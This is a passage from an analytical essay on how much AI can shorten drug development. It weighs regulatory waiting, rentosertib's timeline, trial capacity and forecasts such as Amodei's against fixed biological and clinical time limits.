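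In Applied Clinical Trials, IQVIA's Brian O'Dwyer suggests that AI could help sponsors decide earlier and have the next trial ready sooner. That is plausible for the part of the gap spent on analysis and planning, though his company sells such services. Asimov Press expects AI to help only marginally unless regulation is deeply reformed.

Some of that reform needs little or no new law. The FDA can already let a trial begin before the 30 days are over, and hospitals can accept another committee's ethics review. Replacing the IND with an Australian-style notification would be a much larger change. The FDA has asked Congress to create a faster route for INDs, according to Mondaq.

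### What the waiting protects

Epstein and Niazi propose in the Petrie-Flom Center article that regulators state which uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve, and accept any evidence that resolves it. Waiting can be judged in the same way. A month for a toxicologist to check the first dose may prevent a death, but leaving a contract unread for that long does not make anyone safer.

Even a careful review does not guarantee that a first human trial is safe. Britain's regulator and an ethics committee had both approved the TGN1412 trial that nearly killed six volunteers in 2006. The doctors dosed the volunteers about ten minutes apart, and the first symptoms appeared within about an hour and a half. If they had treated one person and waited until the next day, the other five would not have been harmed. That precaution adds a day and is now standard in trials of risky drugs.

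A pause between trials can protect people too. In 1993 American researchers gave fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, to 15 patients. An earlier four-week trial had not caused alarm. In the new one, seven patients developed liver failure after about two months or more, and five of them died. If a sponsor moves straight from a four-week trial into a longer one, it may expose new patients before delayed harm has appeared in the earlier ones. Akin's *FDA Makes Moves To Modernize Drug Development, Clinical Trial Paradigm* (2026) warns that trials without the usual gaps may have to monitor patients for longer.

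There is little evidence on whether Australia's system is more dangerous than America's, and Asimov Press gives no figures. Serious harm in early trials is so rare that a comparison would need a very large number of volunteers.

The evidence on final review is better. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the true figure could lie between 1.3 and 28. Downing and colleagues (2017) examined 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to the deadline had later safety problems about twice as often as the rest. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had safety problems about half as often as those with longer reviews.

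Quick review therefore does not seem dangerous in itself. However, the fastest approvals may have been the easiest cases, with large benefits and clean data, while reviewers argued over the doubtful ones until the deadline. If so, forcing a quick decision on every drug would be riskier than the good record of the fastest reviews suggests.

Delay also harms the patients who could have had the drug. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, on the condition that the agency met deadlines, and reviews became much faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that unsafe drugs took away at most 56,000 years of life, on the extreme assumption that faster review caused all the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn. The estimate of years saved depends on how much the new drugs helped,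 which is uncertain, but even its lower end is more than twice the largest estimated loss.

That improvement came from hiring as well as setting deadlines. If AI doubles the number of drugs that reach the FDA but the number of reviewers stays the same, the agency will have to take longer, review each one less closely or let software do part of the checking.

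## What AI has sped up in drug development so far

AI has shortened the laboratory stage for at least some drugs. Rentosertib, a pill for a lung disease, is a good case for judging how much this shortens the total time a drug takes to reach patients. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and the drug is now in Phase III trials.

### How Insilico found the drug

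In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), scar tissue gradually replaces healthy lung. Patients live for a median of three to four years, and the approved drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it.

In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe how Insilico looked for a new target. Its PandaOmics software combined data on patients' tissue with scientific papers, grant applications and trial records, then ranked genes by how promising they looked as targets. The team limited the search to a class of proteins called kinases and filtered for novelty, and a kinase called TNIK ranked first. The researchers had tested the method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it picked out targets that drug companies took up later.

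Other researchers had already linked TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, and at least two compounds that block it existed. But nobody had studied it as a target for IPF, so the software's contribution was to suggest a new use for a known protein.

A second program, Chemistry42, proposed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK whose shape other scientists had already worked out. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The first molecules that blocked TNIK strongly dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so the team had to improve them. Insilico makes and tests about 70 molecules in an average project, according to BiopharmaTrend's *Insilico Medicine Reports Preclinical Benchmarks for AI-Designed Therapeutics*.

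### Rentosertib's calendar

The early dates below come from Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022). The last row is a forecast by Zuojun Xu, who leads the Phase III trial and expects approval three to four years after its start "under favorable conditions" (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the molecule | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 months |
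| Animal safety studies and a microdose trial in eight people | February 2021 to February 2022 | 12 months |
| Start of Phase I to start of Phase II | February 2022 to June 2023 | 16 months |
| Start of Phase II to first Phase III patient | June 2023 to September 2026 | 39 months |
| Phase III and regulatory review | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030 | 36 to 48 months |

If all goes well, the process will take 10 to 11 years. The approval would probably be for China, since all 47 hospitals in the Phase III trial are there.

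Insilico's Phase II trial treated patients for only 12 weeks, or 7% of the 39 months between its start and the first Phase III patient. GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* reported positive results from China in late 2024, but the company did not dose a patient in the next trial for almost two more years. This gap is longer than the 17 months Roland found for all the gaps in a typical programme combined. Insilico may have needed the time to raise money, make enough of the drug and agree on the trial with regulators.

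Recruitment also took much longer in the United States than in China. Phase II trials began in both countries in June 2023, according to Joshua Berkowitz's *AI-Discovered Drug Enters Phase II*. By late 2024, the Chinese trial had enrolled all 71 of its patients and produced results, while the American trial, for which *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* gives a target of 60, was still enrolling. Both trials were testing the same molecule, so its design cannot explain the difference.

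The Phase III trial will enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks. At the median rate that Jacques and colleagues found in publicly funded trials, 47 hospitals would recruit 320 patients in about seven months if they all opened at once. Adding the year of treatment gives about 19 months. The rest of Xu's three to four years has to cover opening the hospitals, slower recruitment, analysis and review.

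### What the trials have found

In the Phase I trial, 78 healthy people tolerated the drug. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the Chinese Phase II trial, which mainly tested safety and assigned patients to one of three doses or a placebo. Depending on the dose, 72% to 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. The most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver problems and diarrhoea.

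The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. The rise is encouraging because it exceeds the smallest change that matters to patients, which *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts at about 80 millilitres. But the difference between the groups could still be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the uncertainty in each group shows it could plausibly be anywhere from about −10 to 250 millilitres.

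By Aitken's averages, a drug that enters Phase III has about a 55% chance of approval (0.64 × 0.86). Rentosertib's chance may be lower because its Phase II trial was small and short. If the drug fails, the time saved in the laboratory will not have brought patients a treatment sooner, though researchers will have learned sooner that TNIK may be the wrong target.

### How much time AI saved

The saving depends on how long the work would have taken without AI, and published estimates vary widely. The table compares each with Insilico's 18 months. It assumes that the whole programme takes 10.5 years, and calculates the share saved as:

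share saved = years saved ÷ (10.5 + years saved)

| Source | Usual time to a candidate drug | Years saved | Share of total time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebenstreit and colleagues | At least 5 to 6 years | 3.5 to 4.5 | 25% to 30% |
| *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* | 3 to 5 years | 1.5 to 3.5 | 13% to 25% |
| *AI Meets IPF* | 2.5 to 4 years | 1 to 2.5 | 9% to 19% |

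The estimates may differ partly because some include the search for a target and others start once a company has chosen one. The shortest estimate comes from Insilico, which has no obvious reason to understate how long the usual process takes.

AI therefore seems to have saved roughly 10% to 30% of the total time. Even if the first stage had taken no time, rentosertib would still need about nine years to complete the others.

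Insilico has kept up its early speed. BiopharmaTrend reports that it nominated 22 candidate drugs between 2021 and 2024, in an average of 13 months each. The fastest took nine months and the slowest took 18. Other companies may save less time. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite industry reports that AI cuts the time and cost of work up to the preclinical stage by 25% to 50%. If that work would otherwise take five years, AI would save 15 to 30 months.

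Claims about speed can also leave out earlier work. In 2019 Insilico announced that its software had designed a molecule against a protein called DDR1 in 21 days. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes critics' objections that the project relied heavily on what chemists already knew about the target, and that the 21 days did not include building the model. The time spent building the model matters less once a company has used the same software for dozens of drugs.

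### Do AI-designed drugs fail less often?

An AI system that chose better drugs could save more time than one that designed them faster, because fewer programmes would fail. The best recent evidence comes from the IQVIA Institute, which compared drugs from small companies that used AI with drugs from small companies that did not. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a Phase I success rate of 75% for the AI-enabled programmes over the latest three years and calls this a substantial advantage over comparable programmes. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few programmes had finished Phase III to compare.

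The analysts included only programmes in which they could verify that AI had played a part, rather than relying on companies' own descriptions. That made the group more reliable but small, and Roland's article does not give its size. If 15 of 20 programmes had passed, for example, the true rate could plausibly be between 53% and 89%. The selection could also favour successful drugs if companies publish more about how they used AI when a drug does well.

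Passing Phase I is little evidence that a drug works. The 78 people in rentosertib's Phase I trial, for example, did not have IPF, so the trial could not show whether the drug helps damaged lungs. Moving on to Phase II depends partly on money. IQVIA compared companies of similar size, but an AI company might still find it easier to raise funds than another company of its size.

Most of the AI-enabled programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target, and few used it to find better targets. This could explain the results, since better chemistry can make a drug safer and easier to absorb but cannot make up for a target that plays little part in the disease. Companies would need better targets to raise success in Phase II.

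Better Phase I results would still be useful if they hold up. With Aitken's average success rates for the other stages, raising the Phase I rate from 52% to 75% would increase a drug's overall chance of approval from 11% to 16%. Companies would then need to test about six drugs for each approval instead of nine. Roland also reasonably argues that if AI were only pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should fail in Phase II, but a moderate increase in failures would be hard to see in such a small group.

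In an earlier analysis from 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found a similar pattern. They estimated success rates for AI-discovered drugs of 80% to 90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. Some drugs may appear in both analyses, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the analyses covered different drugs.

### The most advanced drugs in late 2026

In August 2026 Transformer reported that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market. Which drug comes closest depends on what counts as AI. Insilico describes its Phase III trial as the first for a drug developed with generative AI. But Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, was already further along. Its designers used machine learning together with software that mainly simulates the physics of how molecules bind.

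| Drug or company | What the software did | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Helped design a molecule for a known target | Takeda reported success in two Phase III trials in December 2025 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Chose the target and proposed molecules | First Phase III patient dosed on 9 September 2026 |
| Isomorphic Labs | Predicts how molecules bind to proteins and helps design new ones | No drug in human trials by mid-November 2026 |

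Some earlier candidates have failed. Recursion, an American company, used AI to analyse images of diseased cells and identified an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible new treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. Early scans in Phase II looked promising, but the improvement did not last, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025. Rentosertib's 12-week results could mislead in the same way, so Phase III needs to follow patients for longer.

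Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind spun out in 2021, has moved more slowly than planned. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved that to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. The company raised another $5 billion in November but had still not moved a drug into human trials, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026).

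The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reports that several of the company's drugs are in the safety studies required before a first human trial. Isomorphic has gone five years without a human trial, which is within Owl Posting's estimate of four to seven years for work before human testing, and it also had to build its software. The company has therefore not yet reached human trials faster than usual, but the delay doesn't show that its drugs are poor.

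By April 2026 regulators had cleared 13 of Insilico's programmes for human trials, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026). The thirteenth is an inhaled form of rentosertib, so the 13 programmes cover fewer than 13 different molecules. Patients have already taken rentosertib as a pill, but the inhaled form still needs its own Phase I trial with about 80 people.

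### Did AI discover Moderna's cancer vaccine?

In August 2026 Moderna and Merck announced that intismeran, a vaccine for people who have had surgery for melanoma, had succeeded in Phase III. The developers used machine learning, but Transformer calls it "a huge stretch" to present the result as proof that AI is now discovering cancer vaccines, as many people in the technology industry did.

The vaccine is different for each patient. Moderna analyses a sample of the tumour to find its mutations, and software helps choose those the immune system is most likely to recognise. The company then makes a strand of mRNA that carries instructions for up to 34 of the mutated fragments, according to Business Today's *Merck, Moderna cancer vaccine clears Phase 3 milestone in melanoma*. However, the idea of training the immune system to attack a tumour's mutations did not come from an AI model.

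The trials also began well before the current generation of AI. Moderna first tested the vaccine in people in 2017 and started its main Phase II trial in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. Five-year results from that trial came out in June 2026.

The Phase III trial enrolled 1,137 patients, all of whom received pembrolizumab, an existing immunotherapy drug. Twice as many received it with the vaccine as received it alone. Adding the vaccine reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 42%, according to *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026). The event formula, adjusted for this uneven split, gives a target of about 160 recurrences or deaths to detect an effect that large, and about 570 to detect a 25% reduction.

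The first Phase III result came at a planned early analysis, before the end-of-year date that one group of investment analysts had expected. Software that chooses better mutations could make future vaccines more effective, and their trials could then finish sooner. But in 2024 the companies raised the possibility of approval based on Phase II data, and BioSpace's *Moderna stock nearly doubles as Merck-partnered mRNA cancer vaccine meets Phase 3* reports that the FDA's response was discouraging. They had to wait about two more years for the larger trial.

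### Why industry averages cannot settle the question yet

The median length of clinical development rose to ten years in 2025, while drug companies were using more AI. This is only weak evidence that AI does not help, because clinical development is measured from the start of Phase I. If AI cut four years from the laboratory work before Phase I on every drug, the median would not change. Roland reports that most of the AI research deals drug companies signed in 2025 were for discovery, which mostly happens before Phase I.

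A drug that finished a ten-year programme in 2025 entered Phase I in about 2015, after chemists had designed it. Insilico submitted its first paper on generating molecules with AI in June 2016, and DeepMind released its predicted structures of human proteins in July 2021. Few of the drugs behind the 2025 median could have benefited from either.

AI that helps to run trials could affect the figures sooner, because a sponsor can start using patient-matching software in a trial that is already recruiting. But enrolment took longer in 2025, which is weak evidence that such software has not yet sped up the industry as a whole. The evidence is weak because the mix of trials also shifted towards cancer, and enrolment might have taken even longer without the software.

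Phase II success rates should provide better evidence. If AI raised the rate from 39% to 55%, analysts would need results from about 100 AI-enabled programmes to have a 90% chance of detecting the change. Approvals will take longer, since a drug that entered Phase I in 2022, as rentosertib did, would reach the market in 2032 if its clinical development took the median ten years.

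## How much faster research could go when some waiting is fixed

The drugs now in trials came from weaker AI than researchers already have, so the time AI has saved so far is a poor guide to how fast research could become. Hebenstreit and colleagues approach the question with a simple formula. They divide a project into compressible time, which technology can shorten, and fixed time, which cells, animals or patients need whatever the technology:

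total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration) + fixed time

They apply it to an invented project of 36 months, about the length of a PhD. The researchers spend 24 months on cognitive work, such as reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months in the laboratory, of which three are fixed. The team assumes that AI like today's could double the speed of everything else. A far more advanced system could do the cognitive work 100 times faster and run robots that do the laboratory work 25 times faster. The project would then take:

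(24 ÷ 100) + (9 ÷ 25) + 3 = 3.6 months

The table gives the length of the project in months for each combination.

| | Usual laboratory speed | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cognitive speed | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

AI that only thinks makes this project about three times faster. With the robots as well, it becomes ten times faster.

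Even if all the compressible work took no time, the three fixed months would remain. The greatest possible speed-up is therefore:

ceiling = total time ÷ fixed time = 36 ÷ 3 = 12

If 12 of the 36 months were fixed, the work could go at most three times as fast. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run in sequence.

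The ceiling on speedup depends almost entirely on how much of the time is fixed, and three months out of 36 is a small share for work on living things. In the earlier mouse experiment, breeding, ageing and treating the animals took 64 of the 68 weeks, so the work could have gone at most 1.06 times as fast.

A drug in clinical trials falls in between. Suppose a programme takes ten years: one year of thinking, three of treatment and follow-up, and six of recruitment, contracts, manufacturing and review. Making the thinking 100 times faster would shorten the programme to about nine years. If hospitals, companies and regulators also did their six years of work ten times faster, it would take about 3.6 years. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on work that AI can speed up only if other people change how they operate or patients become easier to find.

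### Are the assumed speeds realistic?

Hebenstreit and colleagues based their factors on 20 speed-ups reported in 16 publications. Many of these speed-ups are for a single task under good conditions. In one case, an AI system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes, a job that human editors said took them 10 to 40 hours.

Some of the laboratory figures also mix latency with throughput, as the paper acknowledges. In one study, a robot chemist that handled 16 samples at a time did 688 experiments in eight days. A person would have needed about half a day for each, so the robot was roughly 40 times faster. But 688 experiments in groups of 16 make 43 batches, or about five a day. If every experiment depended on the result of the last, and the robot ran one batch after another, it would complete about five steps a day and a person would complete two, so the robot would be less than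 three times faster.

The cognitive work also includes waiting, because the team counts publication as cognitive. It cites figures showing that peer review took 17 weeks in one study, although reviewers spend about six hours on a paper in each round. Preprints take an average of 199 days to appear in a journal. If journals kept that pace, the project's fixed time would rise from three months to about nine and a half, and its ceiling would fall to 3.8. The delay matters less in practice because other scientists can read a preprint on the day it appears.

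The team also asked eight biomedical researchers to judge the factors of 100 and 25 against a project each had led. The projects took 72 months on average, including 52 months of cognitive work. If none of the other 20 months could be shortened, the average project could go at most 3.6 times faster.

Seven of the eight thought the factor for carrying out experiments was too high, and seven said the same about coming up with hypotheses. All seven who rated experimental design also thought its factor was too high. One of the eight pointed out that taking blood from 200 people "simply take[s] a definite time". They were more open to large gains in paperwork, and four found a hundredfold speed-up in preparing manuscripts plausible. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to limit progress at least moderately, and six called it a major or crucial limit.

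Eight researchers are too few to settle the question. Even if the team had chosen them at random, agreement among seven of the eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. The team instead approached people who had recently published in leading journals, and showed them the reported speed-ups before asking for their views, which may have influenced the answers. The eight were also judging machines that do not exist yet.

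Their doubts change the result less than one might expect. If cognitive work became only ten times faster and laboratory work only five times faster, the 36-month project would take 7.2 months, which is still five times faster than today. Raising the fixed time from three months to 12 would lengthen the project more than both of those slower speeds combined.

### Why more candidate drugs may not bring more approvals

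The fixed-time formula describes one project. It leaves out how many projects can run at once, which for drugs depends largely on the supply of trial participants:

approvals per year = (participants per year ÷ participants used per drug entering trials) × success rate

Suppose that 100,000 people a year join trials. A drug needs 60 of them in Phase I, 280 in Phase II and 4,000 in Phase III. Half of drugs pass Phase I, 40% of those pass Phase II, and half of the rest pass both Phase III and regulatory review, so one in ten succeeds. Because most drugs fail before Phase III, the average drug that enters trials uses:

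60 + (0.5 × 280) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 4,000) = 1,000 participants

There is room for 100 new drugs a year, and ten of them win approval. The table shows what happens when one thing changes.

| Change | Participants per drug | Drugs entering per year | Success rate | Approvals per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Ten times as many candidates | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| All drugs that reach Phase III succeed | 1,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
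| Phase II success doubles to 80% | 1,800 | 56 | 20% | 11 |
| Phase III needs 1,000 people | 400 | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| Every drug succeeds | 4,340 | 23 | 100% | 23 |

Ten times as many candidates would not increase approvals, because there would be no participants to test the extra drugs on. Doubling the success rate doubles approvals if the average drug still uses 1,000 participants. But if the improvement comes in Phase II, the average drug uses more, because twice as many drugs go on to Phase III, where most of the participants are needed. Approvals then rise by only about a tenth. Better Phase I results, the main advantage seen so far in AI-enabled programmes, would help even less. Raising Phase I success from 50% to 75% in this example leaves approvals at about ten.

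Even perfect drugs would increase approvals only 2.3-fold if their trials stayed the same size. Smaller trials would increase approvals more, and they become possible when drugs have larger effects. AI could also help by predicting which drugs will fail in Phase III. If sponsors dropped all of those drugs before that phase, the average drug would use 600 participants and approvals would rise to about 17 a year, without any improvement in the drugs.

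Trials can also use fewer patients by selecting them more carefully. The University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer’s medicines* describes a model that predicts whether, and how fast, people with early memory problems will develop Alzheimer's disease. Its predictions were three times as accurate as standard clinical assessments. Researchers used it to divide patients from an earlier trial into groups and examine the drug's effect in each. A sponsor that enrolled only the group most likely to benefit might need a smaller trial, but would have to screen more people to fill it. A new trial would also have to confirm the choice of group, because differences found by dividing up old results can be due to chance.

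The example assumes that participants are scarce. That is true for progeria and some cancers with rare mutations, but existing Alzheimer's trials need less than 1% of patients. When patients are plentiful, more good drug candidates could attract money for more trial sites, and approvals would rise. A sponsor with more candidates can also pick the best ones, which raises the success rate.

Markov Bio, a biotechnology company, argues that basic biology has sped up without a matching acceleration in medical progress. We would expect this if testing were the limit, but also if the remaining diseases were harder, so it does not show which explanation is right.

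### Research that has to wait for the last result

When each experiment depends on the result of the last, the least time the research can take is:

time needed = number of serial cycles × shortest cycle time

If solving a disease takes three one-year cycles, researchers could do it in three years. If each cycle takes four years, they need 12, so they cannot finish within a decade however many laboratories join in. Faster thinking removes the pause between cycles, and it may reduce the number of cycles if researchers learn more from each one.

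Researchers can sometimes test many drugs at once instead of one after another. If each drug has a 10% chance of working, a company that tests one at a time needs ten attempts on average to find one that works. If it tests 30 different drugs at once, the chance that at least one works is 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰), and it gets the results in the time of a single attempt.

That calculation assumes that the drugs fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that all 30 rest on the same theory of the disease, which has a 50% chance of being wrong. If the theory is right, each drug has a 20% chance of working, so the average is still 10%. But the chance that at least one works is now only about 50%, and it would be about the same with 300 drugs. If the theory is wrong, researchers find out at the end of the cycle and start the next one with a new theory. Something similar happened in Alzheimer's research.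 Companies tested many drugs against amyloid over two decades before any clearly slowed the disease, and those that did slowed it only modestly.

### A century of progress in ten years

Dario Amodei's forecast is far more ambitious than the 36-month example. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He counts the five to ten years from the arrival of AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct experiments through robots or people.

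Amodei accepts that experiments have a fixed latency and that researchers must repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. For that reason he doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year. His case for ten years rests on four claims:

1. A few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
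2. Better thinking could produce them at least ten times as fast. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool.
3. Many of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel.
4. Drugs that work very well could get from start to finish in about a year, and each disease would need only "a few tries".

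The CRISPR example is good evidence that some discoveries waited for an idea rather than an experiment. It is weaker evidence about how many others are waiting, because people remember the ideas that worked. Amodei describes his forecast as guesswork, and his company, Anthropic, sells the technology.

The fixed-time ceiling does not rule out the forecast. A hundred years of progress in ten is a tenfold speed-up, which a single project can achieve only if no more than a tenth of its time is fixed. But running ten times as many projects at once could also produce ten times as much progress, even if each took as long as before, which is why the claim about independence matters so much.

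Amodei's forecast is harder to meet when discoveries build on one another. Clinical development now takes about ten years, so in a century researchers could complete at most ten programmes in which each drug depended on the results of the last. To fit all ten into a decade, each would have to take one year. At four years each, researchers could complete only two. The forecast therefore depends on either very short trials or diseases that researchers can learn to treat in a few attempts.

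Amodei's main example of a short trial is the COVID-19 vaccine, which he says was approved in nine months and arguably should have taken about two. But the three weeks between doses and the FDA's two months of safety follow-up add up to almost three months. Meeting his two-month target would have meant accepting less safety data as well as moving faster.

Trial capacity is another obstacle. In the example with 100,000 participants, ten times as many approvals would mean 100 a year. Even if every drug succeeded, each could have only 1,000 participants on average across all three phases. That would be enough for many drugs with large effects, but too few to find rare side effects.

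Amodei has since put more weight on the last stages. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from early 2026, he expects AI to discover drugs so quickly that "the pipeline will get jammed up", and wants regulators to prepare for drugs whose benefits are obvious. He says that COVID-19 vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio about 50 years after a vaccine became available. The polio vaccine is actually about 70 years old, which strengthens his point. He expects AI to spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast".

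### Better drugs and faster trials

The interview prompted Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials more abundant, to write the Asimov Press essay on clinical trials. She attributes the one-year prediction to Amodei, but in the published transcript Patel says "suppose it takes a year" and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster. The misattribution makes little difference to the argument, since Amodei had already, in 2024, given a figure of about one year per drug.

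Teslo's central point is that a trial's success rate is different from its speed. The formulas support this, with two exceptions. First, a trial of a drug with a larger effect needs fewer events, so it is shorter. Second, a higher success rate reduces the number of attempts before the first working treatment. If each attempt takes four years and sponsors make them one at a time, raising the success rate from 10% to 50% cuts the average wait from 40 years to eight, even though each trial runs at the same speed as before.

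She also argues that AI systems for drug discovery need more data from human trials to predict human results with near certainty. Most learn mainly from data on cells and animals, which are an imperfect guide to people, so they can improve only as fast as trials supply human data. She distinguishes large Phase III trials, which mainly confirm that a drug works, from small early trials, which researchers use to learn how it behaves in the body. Because early trials can finish quickly, she wants many more of them.

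How much this slows AI depends on the kind of data. Three rounds of year-long early trials would fit easily into Amodei's decade. But early trials reveal little about outcomes that take many years. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* makes this point about diseases of old age, where data can only accumulate "at the pace of natural aging". Stored samples and old records contain no results for untried treatments.

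A commenter on the Asimov Press essay objects that Teslo is thinking of today's specialised tools, while Amodei means AI at least as capable as the best scientists. Such AI might invent better ways to test drugs, like accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's own cells. If it could cure a disease in a test 100 times faster than a clinical trial, with 99% certainty that the result would carry over to people, the trials might take only a couple of years. The commenter doubts that anyone would insist on 15 years of further study if every patient in a trial were healthy after a few months.

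If nearly everyone who takes a drug recovers from a disease that is rarely survived or cured without it, showing that the drug works takes far fewer than 10,000 patients. Suppose that no more than 5% of patients with some disease recover without treatment. If a new drug had no effect, the chance that the first three patients to take it would all recover would be at most one in 8,000 (0.05³).

The 99% certainty is harder to get. Researchers would have to check the new test against what happens in people, and by the rule of three, they would need about 300 correct predictions in a row to show that it is wrong less than 1% of the time. They could use completed trials for much of this if they were sure the AI had not learned the results during training. They would still need new trials for drugs that work in unfamiliar ways, because the test's record on older kinds of drug might not apply to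 them.

Obvious efficacy also doesn't show that a treatment is safe. Jacob Trefethen and Saloni Dattani, who host a podcast about medical innovation, treat efficacy and safety as separate problems in *Will AI solve medicine?* and then turn to manufacturing and healthcare. In 2025 Trefethen published two essays, *AI will not suddenly lead to an Alzheimer’s cure* and *AI could help lead to an Alzheimer’s cure*. The titles are compatible because a cure that AI helps to find can still take years to test.

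Safety data can take a long time to collect even when a treatment plainly works. A few months after treatment, the boys in the Paris gene therapy trial seemed healthy, but some developed leukaemia years later. A family whose child would otherwise die may reasonably accept that risk. A healthy 50-year-old offered a drug to prevent dementia at 80 has much more to lose, and regulators would want to know what the drug does over several years.

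The strongest objection to this ceiling on research speed is that very capable AI might change the methods themselves. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave this out and assume that researchers keep doing the same kinds of experiment. If a simulation replaced an animal study, that study's fixed time would disappear and the ceiling would rise. The formula estimates how fast research can go with a given set of methods, but it doesn't predict how soon someone will invent better ones.

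### Is the economy too small?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, argue that both sides misidentify what limits medical progress. They believe that extending human life past 120 will take technologies that the world economy is too small to produce, such as machines that repair cells molecule by molecule. In their view, AI would help most by doing every kind of work, so that new industries could grow.

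Their best example is the MRI scanner. They say no amount of spending on medical research could have produced one in 1925, because a modern scanner needs liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and fast computers. Reliable helium plants did not exist until mid-century, and computers that were fast enough did not become affordable until the 1970s. Engineers developed much of this technology for other purposes.

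Their other example, penicillin, is less clear. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, and they say it remained largely a curiosity until wartime industry learned to mass-produce it in the 1940s. But a team at Oxford did not show that penicillin could cure infected mice until 1940, and American factories were making large quantities by 1944. Much of the delay came before anyone had a reason to build the factories. More researchers, or smarter ones, might have shortened that part, as Amodei would expect.

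The argument is most convincing for treatments that need industries nobody has built. It applies much less to a new pill, which existing factories could make. A larger economy could pay for more sites and staff, so more trials could run, but it would not shorten a three-year follow-up. The three men also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They run Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI that automates software engineering, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs.

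### Which diseases could move fastest

The benefit of better AI for research on a disease depends mainly on how soon doctors can see whether a treatment works. For each of the trial lengths already described, the table shows how many trials researchers could complete in ten years if they ran them one after another without pauses.

| Trial | Length | Trials in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone for patients in hospital with COVID-19 | 3 months | About 40 |
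| COVID-19 vaccine, from the start of the main trial to authorisation | 4.5 months | 26 |
| Treatment for prostate cancer that has spread | 3 years | 3 |
| Osteoporosis drug, counting fractures | 2 to 5 years | 2 to 5 |
| Metformin against ageing (planned) | 6 years | 1 |
| Treatment for prostate cancer that has not spread | 18 years | 0 |

Trials can produce results quickly for most infections, because patients recover or get worse within weeks. They can also be quick for advanced cancers that grow fast and for some genetic diseases. Sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis each result from a fault in a single gene, so a treatment that corrects the fault can have an effect large enough for a small trial to detect. Safety follow-up may still take years, especially if the treatment permanently changes a patient's DNA.

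Trials for osteoporosis, early cancers and the prevention of heart disease are slow unless researchers have a reliable surrogate endpoint. Even within one disease, some trials are much faster than others. Researchers can show within months that a drug shrinks large tumours, but to test a drug that prevents tumours, they have to wait for people in the untreated group to develop cancer. Amodei predicts that cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more, and is especially hopeful about drugs that destroy tumours at their earliest stage.

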